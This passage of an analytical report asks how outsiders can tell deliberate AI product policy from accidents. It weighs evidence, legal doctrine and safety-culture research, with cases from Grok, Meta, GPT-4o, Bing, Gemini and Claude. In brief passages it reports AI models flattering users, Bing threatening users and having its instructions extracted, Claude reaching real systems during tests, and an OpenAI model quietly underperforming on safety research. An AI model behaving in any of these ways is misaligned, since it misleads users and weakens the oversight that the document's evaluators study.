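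The speed of a repair is harder to interpret. A company may act quickly because it dislikes the behaviour or because it dislikes the publicity, and outsiders cannot tell which. Speed also depends on technical difficulty, since a company can restore yesterday's model in a day but cannot predict how long it will take to find an obscure bug. The most useful measure is how long the company took to respond after it learned of the behaviour, regardless of when the first newspaper article appeared. By that measure, X was very slow to restrict the undressing of strangers. If a company repairs a fault before anyone outside has noticed it, that is good evidence that it did not want the behaviour, but outsiders only hear about such repairs if the company tells them.

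### Recurrence and rewarded behaviour

When the same fault comes back, the company has either failed to fix it or decided to tolerate it. An outsider can't tell which without some idea of how hard the fix is. Sycophancy returns because nobody knows how to train it out completely. But a rule requiring review is enough to stop a single employee from rewriting Grok's prompt, so a second unreviewed change is much harder to excuse.

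The last clue is whether the behaviour raised a number that the company cared about, such as daily visits. Such a rise is compatible with both policy and accident, although people tend to treat the motive it supplies as proof of policy. Managers may choose a behaviour because it raises the metric, or they may train and select models on the metric and get the behaviour without anyone having chosen it. GPT-4o's flattery seems to have arisen in the second way. The metric also helps to explain why a fault lasts, because a harmful feature that raises the metric will not look like a fault to managers who judge by it.

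### Which evidence deserves the most trust?

Documents that a court forces a company to hand over should rank first as evidence. Staff wrote them before anyone expected a scandal, and a company that forges or hides them risks a penalty. Their weakness is that the plaintiff decides which messages to quote, and the company may fight to keep the rest sealed.

Leaked documents come next if the company confirms that they are genuine, as Meta did. A leak tends to consist of one document without the surrounding emails, so it can show what the rule was without showing why anyone wanted it.

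Published prompts rank third. Anyone can read and test them, which is a great advantage over a leak, and they are good evidence that an instruction existed. But they are poor evidence that there were no other instructions, because the developer decides what to publish. xAI's collection, for example, never contained the retired line that the company blamed for the Nazi posts.

Former employees can explain motives that no document records, but they remember selectively, may hold grudges and often saw only their own team's part. Matching accounts from several people who spoke independently are much more persuasive than one person's. How many come forward depends partly on the employer. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, noted that OpenAI had made its whistleblowing policy public while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish theirs, so outsiders cannot tell how well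 those three companies protect staff who speak out.

An outsider should rely least on the company's own account when judging motive, but that account may be the only evidence of the mechanism. Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator needs to find the cause of an incident with an AI agent: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the software tools the agent used. The developer holds most of these. Even with them, the same paper points out, the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy was not obvious to OpenAI. An investigator would also need emails and minutes to learn who overruled whom, since logs would not show this.

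A company's public statement may also sound surer than the company is. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just under two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement was not false, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was. Companies probably edit their explanations of incidents in a similar way. An admission that hurts the company deserves more weight, so OpenAI's statement that releasing the April update was "the wrong call" is one of the more believable in the record.

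### The clues applied to Grok, Meta and GPT-4o

| | Grok's Nazi posts, July 2025 | Grok's pictures of undressed adults | Meta's romantic talk with minors | GPT-4o's flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Encouraged politically incorrect claims, not praise of Hitler | No known rule allowing it | Allowed it | Forbade it |
| Approval | xAI chose one line; it says others returned by mistake | xAI opened the tool to everyone on X | Legal, policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist | For the launch, not for flattery |
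| Warnings | None known from inside | Repeated, according to two people | Several, from senior staff | Testers' doubts, overruled |
| Repair | Removed instructions, later restored one | Limited the tool in stages | Deleted the passages | Restored an older model, later changed the training |
| Speed | Within a day, amid an outcry | Months after the first reports | Months after the first reports, once Reuters asked | Four days after launch, amid complaints |
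| Recurrence | Other political faults in February and May | Still some pictures in February 2026 | Passages survived an exposé in April | Restored model also flattered |
| Rewarded metric | No known gain | Record engagement on X | Probably, but no document proves it | Users approved and came back more |
| Best reading | Mixed case | Policy | Policy, with explicit talk a mixed case | Accident, after a deliberate launch |

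Adding up the rows would be a mistake. Several of the clues about GPT-4o reflect badly on OpenAI, but they concern how careful the company was, and they do not outweigh its published rule against flattery and its quick withdrawal of the update. Some clues also overlap. Public exposure can lead to the quick repair, the deleted rule and the leaked warning all at once, so an outsider who counts them separately is counting the same event three times.

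The column on Grok's pictures is the least secure, because it has no written rule and the evidence of warnings comes from two people.

### Bing, Gemini and Claude

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine Bing to testers on 7 February 2023, using an underlying model trained by OpenAI. Within days the chatbot had insulted and threatened users, and it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. A student coaxed it into revealing its instructions, which Microsoft confirmed to The Verge. They told the chatbot to give interesting, entertaining and engaging answers but to avoid controversy. Microsoft wrote on its blog that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes mirrored a user's tone in a way the company had not intended. On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five turns, which made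 the product less engaging. It did not remove any instruction permitting the behaviour, apparently because there was none. All this points to an accident, but the earlier warnings reflect less well on Microsoft. A user had complained about a rude version of the bot on the company's own forum in November 2022, and The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against launching so quickly.

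Google's Gemini incident clearly combined deliberate policy with accidental failure. In February 2024 people noticed that the chatbot, asked for German soldiers of 1943, drew some of them as Black or Asian. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from generating any pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended. Google had therefore chosen the aim but not the pictures of soldiers, which embarrassed it and gained it nothing. Grok's praise of Hitler was a similar case with the opposite politics. In both cases a developer gave its system a political or social leaning and the system carried it to an absurd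 or hateful extreme. Anyone who calls one a policy and the other a glitch should check that the evidence differs, and not just their sympathies. xAI and Google both defended the original aim after apologising for the result, so the aim was policy in each case. Grok's result was much more harmful, but the harm doesn't show whether anyone chose it.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude had become worse, and some suspected the company of a deliberate policy of quietly degrading it to save computing power. On 17 September, Anthropic published a technical account in which it blamed three separate bugs and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change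 to how the company spread its traffic. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third made the software sometimes discard the most likely next word. These details support Anthropic's account, since the faults began on different dates and affected different models, and putting Thai characters into English answers would not save money. The repair took weeks because the bugs were hard to find. Overlapping faults gave users inconsistent symptoms, the company's standard evaluations missed them, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Still, the explanation is the company's own, and outsiders have not seen the server records behind it.

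### Why open developers look accident-prone

Suppose two developers each have ten accidents and four policy incidents in a year. The first publishes eight of its accidents, the second publishes one, and one policy incident leaks from each. On the public record, the first developer looks eight times as accident-prone as the second, and policy seems to account for half of the second's incidents. Both impressions are wrong, because the two developers had the same number of each kind of incident.

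The record of real incidents can also be incomplete. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. While assembling material for an outside evaluator, staff came across transcripts that the scan had missed, and then found a fourth. They widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

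A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases with minimal effects outside the company, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A developer that never searched its transcripts would not have found these incidents to report.

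Press reports give outsiders only some of the evidence they need. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined the 962 incidents then in the press-based AI Incident Database in *From Incidents to Insights*. Since the database's editors began recording official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. Many incidents in which a large technology company both built and ran the system drew few or no formal responses. So for most incidents, outsiders have no explanation from the company to examine.

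Policies become public differently from accidents. A company that searches its transcripts will notice a model misbehaving but not one following the rules, and nobody reports a rule that everyone is following. Meta's rules became public through a leak, and its managers' objections through a lawsuit. Prosecutors and reporters pursue harm to children much harder than, say, a rule that makes a chatbot recommend its owner's products, so the known policies are probably more shocking than the typical one. Hoffmann's presumption that doubtful cases are unintentional adds to this imbalance.

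A company's openness can also expose its policies. Outsiders know about Grok's instruction on politically incorrect claims because xAI published its prompts. A rival that used a similar instruction but kept its prompt private would have looked more neutral.

Companies and people who fear punishment are less willing to report incidents voluntarily. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries and found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching lessons and assigning blame. In American aviation, NASA collects voluntary safety reports. Because it does not regulate airlines, it can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. This approach suits accidents, where the company and the public both want to know what went wrong. It would do less for policy incidents, because the people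 with the most to report are often the ones who approved the policy.

Anyone comparing developers should therefore ask how each incident came to light. Counting only the incidents that outsiders discovered is fairer than counting all of them, although it still favours companies with fewer users and less press attention.

### What embedded evaluators can see, and what they may publish

Since the autumn of 2026, a few outsiders have been able to look at some of the internal evidence. In July, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, proposed how independent researchers could investigate incidents in which AI agents act against people's intentions, including what access they would need and how they should share their findings. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes'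 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed that METR review entirely, although it removed nothing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract clauses requiring outside testers to submit publications for written approval, including one that made the contract's own terms confidential.

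METR's first large study under the new arrangement asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such access lets an evaluator compare a company's public statements with its internal ones, as an outsider would need to do to tell a policy from an accident.

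The public saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR was entitled to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgment. Anthropic answers that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That is a fair reason to hide training methods, but it would be a poor one for hiding who approved a rule about flirting with children, since competitors could not copy anything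 from that information.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their access is narrower. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a few models, OpenAI's alignment evaluations and many past transcripts. OpenAI decides on any request for more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted version of its findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see all of them.

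Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. The terms most relevant to internal decisions are those on publication, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

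According to employees, OpenAI staff discussed GPT-4o's flattery in a Slack channel before the launch. Under these terms, if a tester had told an assessor about the channel, the assessor could not have published this without OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, which would have been in Slack. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI when it talks to employees who are not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

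The assessors at OpenAI are studying deception, monitoring and attempts by models to escape control, and METR's first big study at Anthropic was about the pace of research. None of this work covers why a company launched a consumer product over its staff's objections, and neither arrangement extends to xAI or Meta, where the clearest policy incidents took place.

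## Are accidents also the result of choices?

There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to flatter people so excessively, but people at the company made almost every decision that led to the flattery. They set the weights of the reward signals, decided which tests could block a launch, and chose the launch date. Most accidents with AI products result from similar decisions. Critics of the distinction between policy and accident therefore argue that it lets a company present a risk it knowingly took as bad luck.

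### Does the word "accident" excuse negligence?

Krueger (2023) makes one version of the argument in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. He objects to sorting existential risks (x-risks), which threaten humanity as a whole, into accidents and misuse. He argues that companies that release a dangerous technology carelessly should know better, and that some of the people involved almost certainly do. In his view, calling the outcome an accident makes it sound unpredictable. He thinks misuse is the wrong word too, because hardly anyone wants a disaster, and most people are just willing to accept some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves.

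Several people replied that people blame each other for accidents all the time. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", came closer to excusing people, since it suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes noted that the official commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Engineers use the word in the same way. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, which applies accident research to failed engineering projects, defines accidents as "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)".

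Krueger answered that people who say "accident" often go on to reason as if nobody could have foreseen the event. He is probably right about companies' public statements. xAI's head of legal affairs called Grok's Nazi posts "a bug, plain and simple", and a reader who accepts that has little reason to ask who approved the code. But a harsher word might not help much. When one commenter suggested "recklessness", Rob Bensinger replied that developers would not feel reckless and would conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

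Krueger's more important point, which does not depend on vocabulary, is that dividing incidents into only accidents and misuse leaves out cases where a company knowingly risks an outcome it does not want. Sebastian Farquhar, summarising Krueger's view in the same discussion, placed such events between the two, as negligent but unintended.

### Decisions further back

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already explained why people overlook such decisions. Someone who asks whether a harm was an accident or misuse tends to look only at the last step before it, where a system misbehaved or a person abused it, but the causes often go back much further. Their example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision software, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency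 brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. A more cautious engineer at Uber, or anyone who replaced that engineer, would have faced the same pressure.

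This strengthens the case that accidents come from choices, but makes it harder to say whose choices they were. If any company in OpenAI's position would have felt the same need to please users, the flattery reflects competition between chatbots as well as OpenAI's decisions. In *Misalignment and misuse*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2020) argues more generally that outcomes result from many interacting choices, so it may make no sense to attribute them to one party's values.

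Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, rather than as a third category alongside accident and misuse. That seems right for product incidents. Competition can explain why a manager was tempted to skip a test, but the manager still decided whether to skip it.

### What disasters in other industries imply about blame

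The critics can draw on decades of research into industrial disasters. The psychologist James Reason divided unsafe acts into errors, where an action or plan goes wrong, and violations, where people deliberately break a safety rule. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008), he stresses that people who break a rule usually intend to do so but don't intend the harm. At Chernobyl in 1986, for example, the operators shut down one safety system after another so that engineers could test a device meant to make the reactor safer.

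Reason also looked for causes beyond the people at the scene. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. Only two officers were available to supervise three widely separated tasks, and the captain assumed the doors were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Managers had earlier refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge. The company later fitted these lights to its other ferries for a few hundred pounds each.

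In Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each layer of an organisation's defences has holes, and an accident happens when failures at several levels combine. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* lists poor management decisions and flawed design among the latent (hidden) failures, so an investigator who blames only the crew has stopped too early. OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy resembles the ferry's missing lights, because each would have been an inexpensive precaution against a known danger.

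The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody planned for, and tight coupling leaves little time to step in before one failure leads to the next. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow thought it unfair to blame them for misunderstanding what was happening. He held the people who decide to build and run such systems responsible, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

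GPT-4o's flattery fits only half of Perrow's theory. The training changes seem to have interacted in the way he described. But launching a chatbot update is not a tightly coupled process, and nothing about the technology forced the company to release this one before understanding it.

Diane Vaughan, another American sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven astronauts in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concluded that NASA's managers had largely followed the safety rules, though Vaughan had expected to find that they broke them to keep to their schedule. Engineers had noticed years earlier that hot gas was damaging the seals, which the design was not supposed to allow. They analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and flew again, and each safe return made slightly worse damage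 seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, but their own managers overruled them after NASA challenged the engineers' evidence.

Vaughan's account makes it hard to blame any one person, because nobody decided to accept the whole risk. But staff approved every step towards the disaster, and their superiors set the schedule and budget they worked under. Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT, although the public evidence is limited. The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was already sycophantic, and a team that compares each new version only with the previous one can easily miss a gradual increase in flattery.

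### Choosing a risk and choosing an outcome

Reason, Perrow and Vaughan all found choices behind accidents, but the people who made those choices did not want the accidents. For example, one driver chooses to speed to catch a train and hits a cyclist, while another steers at a cyclist on purpose. Both may deserve prison, but only the second driver wanted the collision.

For AI products, too, we can ask whether the developer would have been content if the behaviour had never appeared. xAI told its companion Ani to be extremely jealous, so its staff would have treated an easygoing Ani as a fault to correct. OpenAI would presumably have been glad to launch GPT-4o if training had made it warm, clever and candid. The answer is less clear when an unwanted behaviour serves one of the company's goals, as GPT-4o's flattery did by bringing users back.

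When a system misbehaves by accident, its developer also has its own reasons to look for the fault, even if nobody outside the company intervenes. A developer whose system is following its rules has no such reason until somebody objects to them. Meta's contractors had no reason to report a bot that flirted within the limits, and Meta allowed the flirting until a reporter asked about it. The wish to fix an accident can still be weak. OpenAI wanted less flattery, but not enough to give up the restored version's gains in maths and coding.

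The objection would also make every accident count as policy. Ezell and colleagues trace incidents with AI agents through a chain of causes that includes choices about training and design. Anyone who follows such a chain far enough will reach a decision, since somebody built the system and set the budget. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the assumptions in an accident model influence the results of the analysis. An investigator looking for management choices will always find some. By that standard, the bug that put Thai characters into Claude's answers would count as policy, because Anthropic chose the software. It is more useful to ask how close a choice was to the behaviour and whether the people who made it could have foreseen the danger.

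### Just culture and the GPT-4o launch

If there are choices behind every accident, managers must decide which choices deserve punishment. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) recommends a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes without fear but also know which conduct is unacceptable. He argues that punishing every unsafe act would be unfair and would discourage people from reporting mistakes, while a blanket amnesty would protect the few who behave outrageously.

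David Marx, an American aircraft engineer who later took a law degree, developed a version that is common in healthcare. He described it in an interview with AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality. It sorts conduct into three classes:

- Human error is inadvertent, as when a driver drifts over the speed limit without noticing.
- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that increases the risk, often because the person no longer sees the danger or thinks it is justified.
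- Recklessness is conscious disregard of a serious and unjustifiable risk.

Managers console people who make errors, coach those who take shortcuts and discipline those who are reckless. ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* adds that the remedy for human error is to redesign the system, and warns managers not to base their response on how bad the outcome was. A nurse who makes a fatal slip has behaved no worse than one who makes the same slip without causing harm.

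Reason recommends judging each unsafe act separately. That suits the GPT-4o launch, which involved at least four decisions.

| OpenAI's decision | What staff knew | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the training changes | Each had looked beneficial separately | Human error |
| Having no launch test for sycophancy | They had discussed the risk "for a while" | At-risk behaviour |
| Launching despite the testers' doubts | Disputed: that the model felt "slightly off", or that it flattered users | At-risk behaviour, or recklessness if the people who decided knew about the flattery |
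| Restoring a version that also flattered | Altman knew that the problem was older than the April update | Between at-risk behaviour and recklessness |

For doubtful cases, Reason borrows a "substitution test" from Neil Johnston. Under this test, blame is inappropriate if a comparable person would probably have done the same in the circumstances. The result for the missing sycophancy test is ambiguous. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so a comparable company had seen the need. But models from many developers flatter their users, which suggests that others might have launched something similar. The substitution test also works badly if a whole industry has come to take the same shortcut, as Vaughan's work would lead one to expect.

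GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide for the aviation industry, describes another of Reason's tests, which is whether someone knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely. Launching despite vague doubts about tone probably does not meet that description, but launching after colleagues had specifically complained about flattery comes much closer. A fair judgement therefore depends on whether the complaint reached the people who approved the release.

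The restored version is harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have used an older one instead. Reason notes, however, that a surgeon who foresees that a patient may die is not reckless if the operation is worth the risk. OpenAI could argue that better maths and coding were worth some flattery. That argument was weaker for users in distress, and OpenAI had had some warning about those users since March.

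Just culture fits a company's leaders less well, because much of its leniency comes from the fact that pilots and nurses work in systems that other people designed. Reason estimates that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless, but there are no grounds to expect the same share among executives, who set the targets and decide how many testers to hire. A later chart by the psychologist Patrick Hudson, which GAIN reproduces, partly corrects for this. For routine rule-breaking, Hudson recommends coaching at every level of the organisation, including for the managers who condoned it.

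### When does a repeated accident become a policy?

Dagon, a commenter on Krueger's post, observed that "accident" often implies a single unexpected outcome rather than a recurring risk. A developer that lets the same accident keep happening does seem to have made a decision about it, but it is hard to say when.

A warning usually comes too early to make a later accident a choice, because the developer may reasonably doubt the warning or expect its safeguards to work. An accident that follows a warning is more blameworthy, but it is still an accident.

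A first incident shows that the danger is real. American aviation rules take a person's earlier violations into account. Under the rules that Reason quotes, a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can escape a penalty only if the regulator has found no other violation in the previous five years. Even so, a repeat does not prove that anyone accepted the result. Reason thinks a history of slips calls for retraining and does not necessarily make the latest one more culpable. GAIN notes that repeated errors can come from the person or from a task that makes errors likely. A pilot can blame a badly designed cockpit, but an AI developer is also responsible for the system's design, so after a first incident it is fair to ask what the developer has changed.

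A company that promises to fix a fault knows about it and believes, or at least says, that it can stop it. In May 2025, after the second unapproved change to Grok's instructions, xAI promised that employees could no longer change its prompts without review. In July, according to xAI, a code update put retired instructions back into use. If reviewers checked that update and missed the effect, the failure was an accident. If the review never covered code that could alter the prompt, xAI's fix was too narrow, which looks more like negligence. The gap would be a policy only if managers had knowingly let the update skip the promised review.

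None of these events is enough by itself. A repeated accident becomes a policy when the developer knows about the behaviour, has had time to apply a reasonable remedy, and leaves the behaviour in place anyway. A specific warning may be enough if the remedy is as simple as switching off a feature. Breaking a promise may not turn an accident into a policy if nobody knew how to keep the promise, which is why the flattery that remains in OpenAI's later models is still mostly an accident. The company's decision to keep the restored GPT-4o for months is a borderline case, because the remedy was available but would have made the product less capable.

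By this standard, Grok's undressing of strangers had become a policy well before the restrictions of January 2026. In such cases the developer has chosen to tolerate the behaviour rather than designing it, but a company that knowingly keeps a feature running still allows what users do with it.

### A scale of fault and two kinds of behaviour

A comment under Whittlestone's post uses a legal scale of fault that runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents that nobody could have expected. The critics are right that fault comes in degrees and that many so-called accidents belong in the middle of the scale. A developer should not be treated as blameless just because it did not want the result.

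However, the scale measures what the developer knew and how much care it took, not whether the system did what the developer had chosen. Byrnes called the distinction between chosen and unchosen behaviour "pretty solid", while admitting that some cases are unclear. Krueger replied that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications. Grok's case supports this view, since xAI asked for political incorrectness without saying exactly how far it should go. Mixed cases like this blur the boundary, but the two kinds of behaviour are still distinct. Perfect engineering would have prevented GPT-4o's flattery and probably Grok's praise of Hitler, but it would not have stopped Meta's chatbots from flirting with children, because the rules allowed it.

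## How do courts and regulators treat the difference?

When an AI system causes harm, American courts usually ask what the company knew, how careful it was and what it told the public. They seldom have to decide whether the system did what its developer had chosen. The kind of claim determines which of the three questions matters, so a company can lose a case over an accident or win one over a deliberate policy.

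| Legal idea | What the plaintiff must prove | Usual effect on the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and this caused the harm | Damages that cover the loss |
| Recklessness | The company knew of a serious and unjustifiable risk and ignored it | May add punitive damages |
| Knowledge | The company was practically certain that the harm would follow | Much the same as for intent |
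| Intent | The company wanted the harm | Punitive damages, and sometimes criminal charges |
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its own design and hurt someone, however careful the company was | Damages that cover the loss |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Damages that cover the loss |
| Deception | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them | Orders to stop, and often refunds; penalties may require a knowing or wilful violation |
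| Unfairness | The practice caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh | The same as for deception |

The four degrees of fault resemble those in the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for criminal laws that many states have drawn on. In civil cases, courts generally treat a company as having intended a harm if it knew the harm was practically certain. But they usually require the company to have known this about harm to particular people, because otherwise every carmaker would count as intending road deaths.

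A company's internal decisions matter most when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages. In California, where many of the private suits against OpenAI are pending, this requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must generally also show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards. A warning that circulated only among junior staff might therefore help prove negligence without supporting punitive damages.

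### Is a sycophantic chatbot badly designed or badly made?

Product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects, such as a crack in a bottle, from design defects, such as a shape that makes the bottle tip over. This distinction resembles the one between accident and policy, but a plaintiff can win either kind of case without showing what the company intended.

AI models don't fit neatly into the division between manufacturing defects and design defects. GPT-4o's flattery departed from OpenAI's published guidelines, so a plaintiff could argue that it was a manufacturing defect, which would not require them to propose a better design. OpenAI could reply that the flattery was part of the design, because every user received the same model and it came out exactly as the company had trained it. That reply would probably succeed, but it would concede that an unwanted behaviour can be a design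 defect. Anthropic's bug that put Thai characters into a few English answers is closer to a manufacturing defect, because it affected only some answers.

A competitor's product is often the best evidence for a design claim. Other chatbots' refusals to undress people in images would help a plaintiff show that xAI had a reasonable alternative, regardless of its intent. The plaintiff may first have to establish that a chatbot is a product, since product liability law developed around physical goods. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's companion app as a product and allowed claims about its design to proceed.

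### Virginia and Oregon against Grok's developer

The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar consumer protection suits on 23 November 2026 against defendants including SpaceX, X and xAI. Virginia says weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", which amounts to a claim that Grok's sexualised images resulted from deliberate product policy. The state alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. It also alleges that restricting the image tool to paying users just made the abuse profitable, Rankin reports.

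Virginia's legal claim, which is narrower than its slogan, is that the companies misrepresented the safeguards they had put in place and enforced. If they did, it hardly matters whether the safeguards were weak by choice or through incompetence.

The part of this claim about X's January statements on its new limits looks vulnerable. Virginia calls them misleading because people could still make such images in the separate app and on the website. But xAI had said that month that the app would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing only where they were illegal. Virginia's argument will depend largely on whether an ordinary reader of the announcement would have noticed that exception.

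xAI answered that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections. It said it suspends offenders' accounts and notifies the police. This is a better answer to a charge of wanting the images than to either of the likelier legal claims. In a product case, misuse is a weak defence if the company should have foreseen it, and in a deception case the question is whether the company's statements were true.

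Intent matters again when the court sets the penalty. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each "willful violation", an order to stop and the surrender of any profits. At that rate, 10,000 violations would cost $25 million, though the number of violations depends on whether the court counts statements, images or people. Virginia's statute protects a company from most liability if the violation was a genuine error that happened despite reasonable procedures to prevent it, so xAI would benefit from showing that the images were an accident. Under Oregon's statute, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law, so many careless violations would qualify.

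Both complaints rely heavily on news reports, so they have added little new evidence so far. If the courts let the suits proceed, the states can demand xAI's internal messages.

### What the Raine family says OpenAI changed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam's death. They alleged a design defect, a failure to warn and negligence, among other claims. In the original complaint, they already blamed deliberate design choices, but they focused on features that made ChatGPT engaging and on rushed safety testing before GPT-4o's first release in May 2024.

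In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice relaxed its written rules on suicide. According to the amended complaint, guidelines from 2022 required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation and offer support. In February 2025, two months before Adam died, it allegedly removed suicide from its list of forbidden content and asked the model only to take care with the subject. Time magazine reported that the amendment changed the family's allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

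OpenAI presumably chose the wording of its rules, so the harder question is why it changed them. An instruction to keep talking could serve engagement, as the family argues. It could also come from advice on helping people in crisis, because a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave a suicidal person alone. The edits fit both explanations. Emails about why OpenAI made them would be much better evidence, as would tests of how the new wording affected conversations about suicide.

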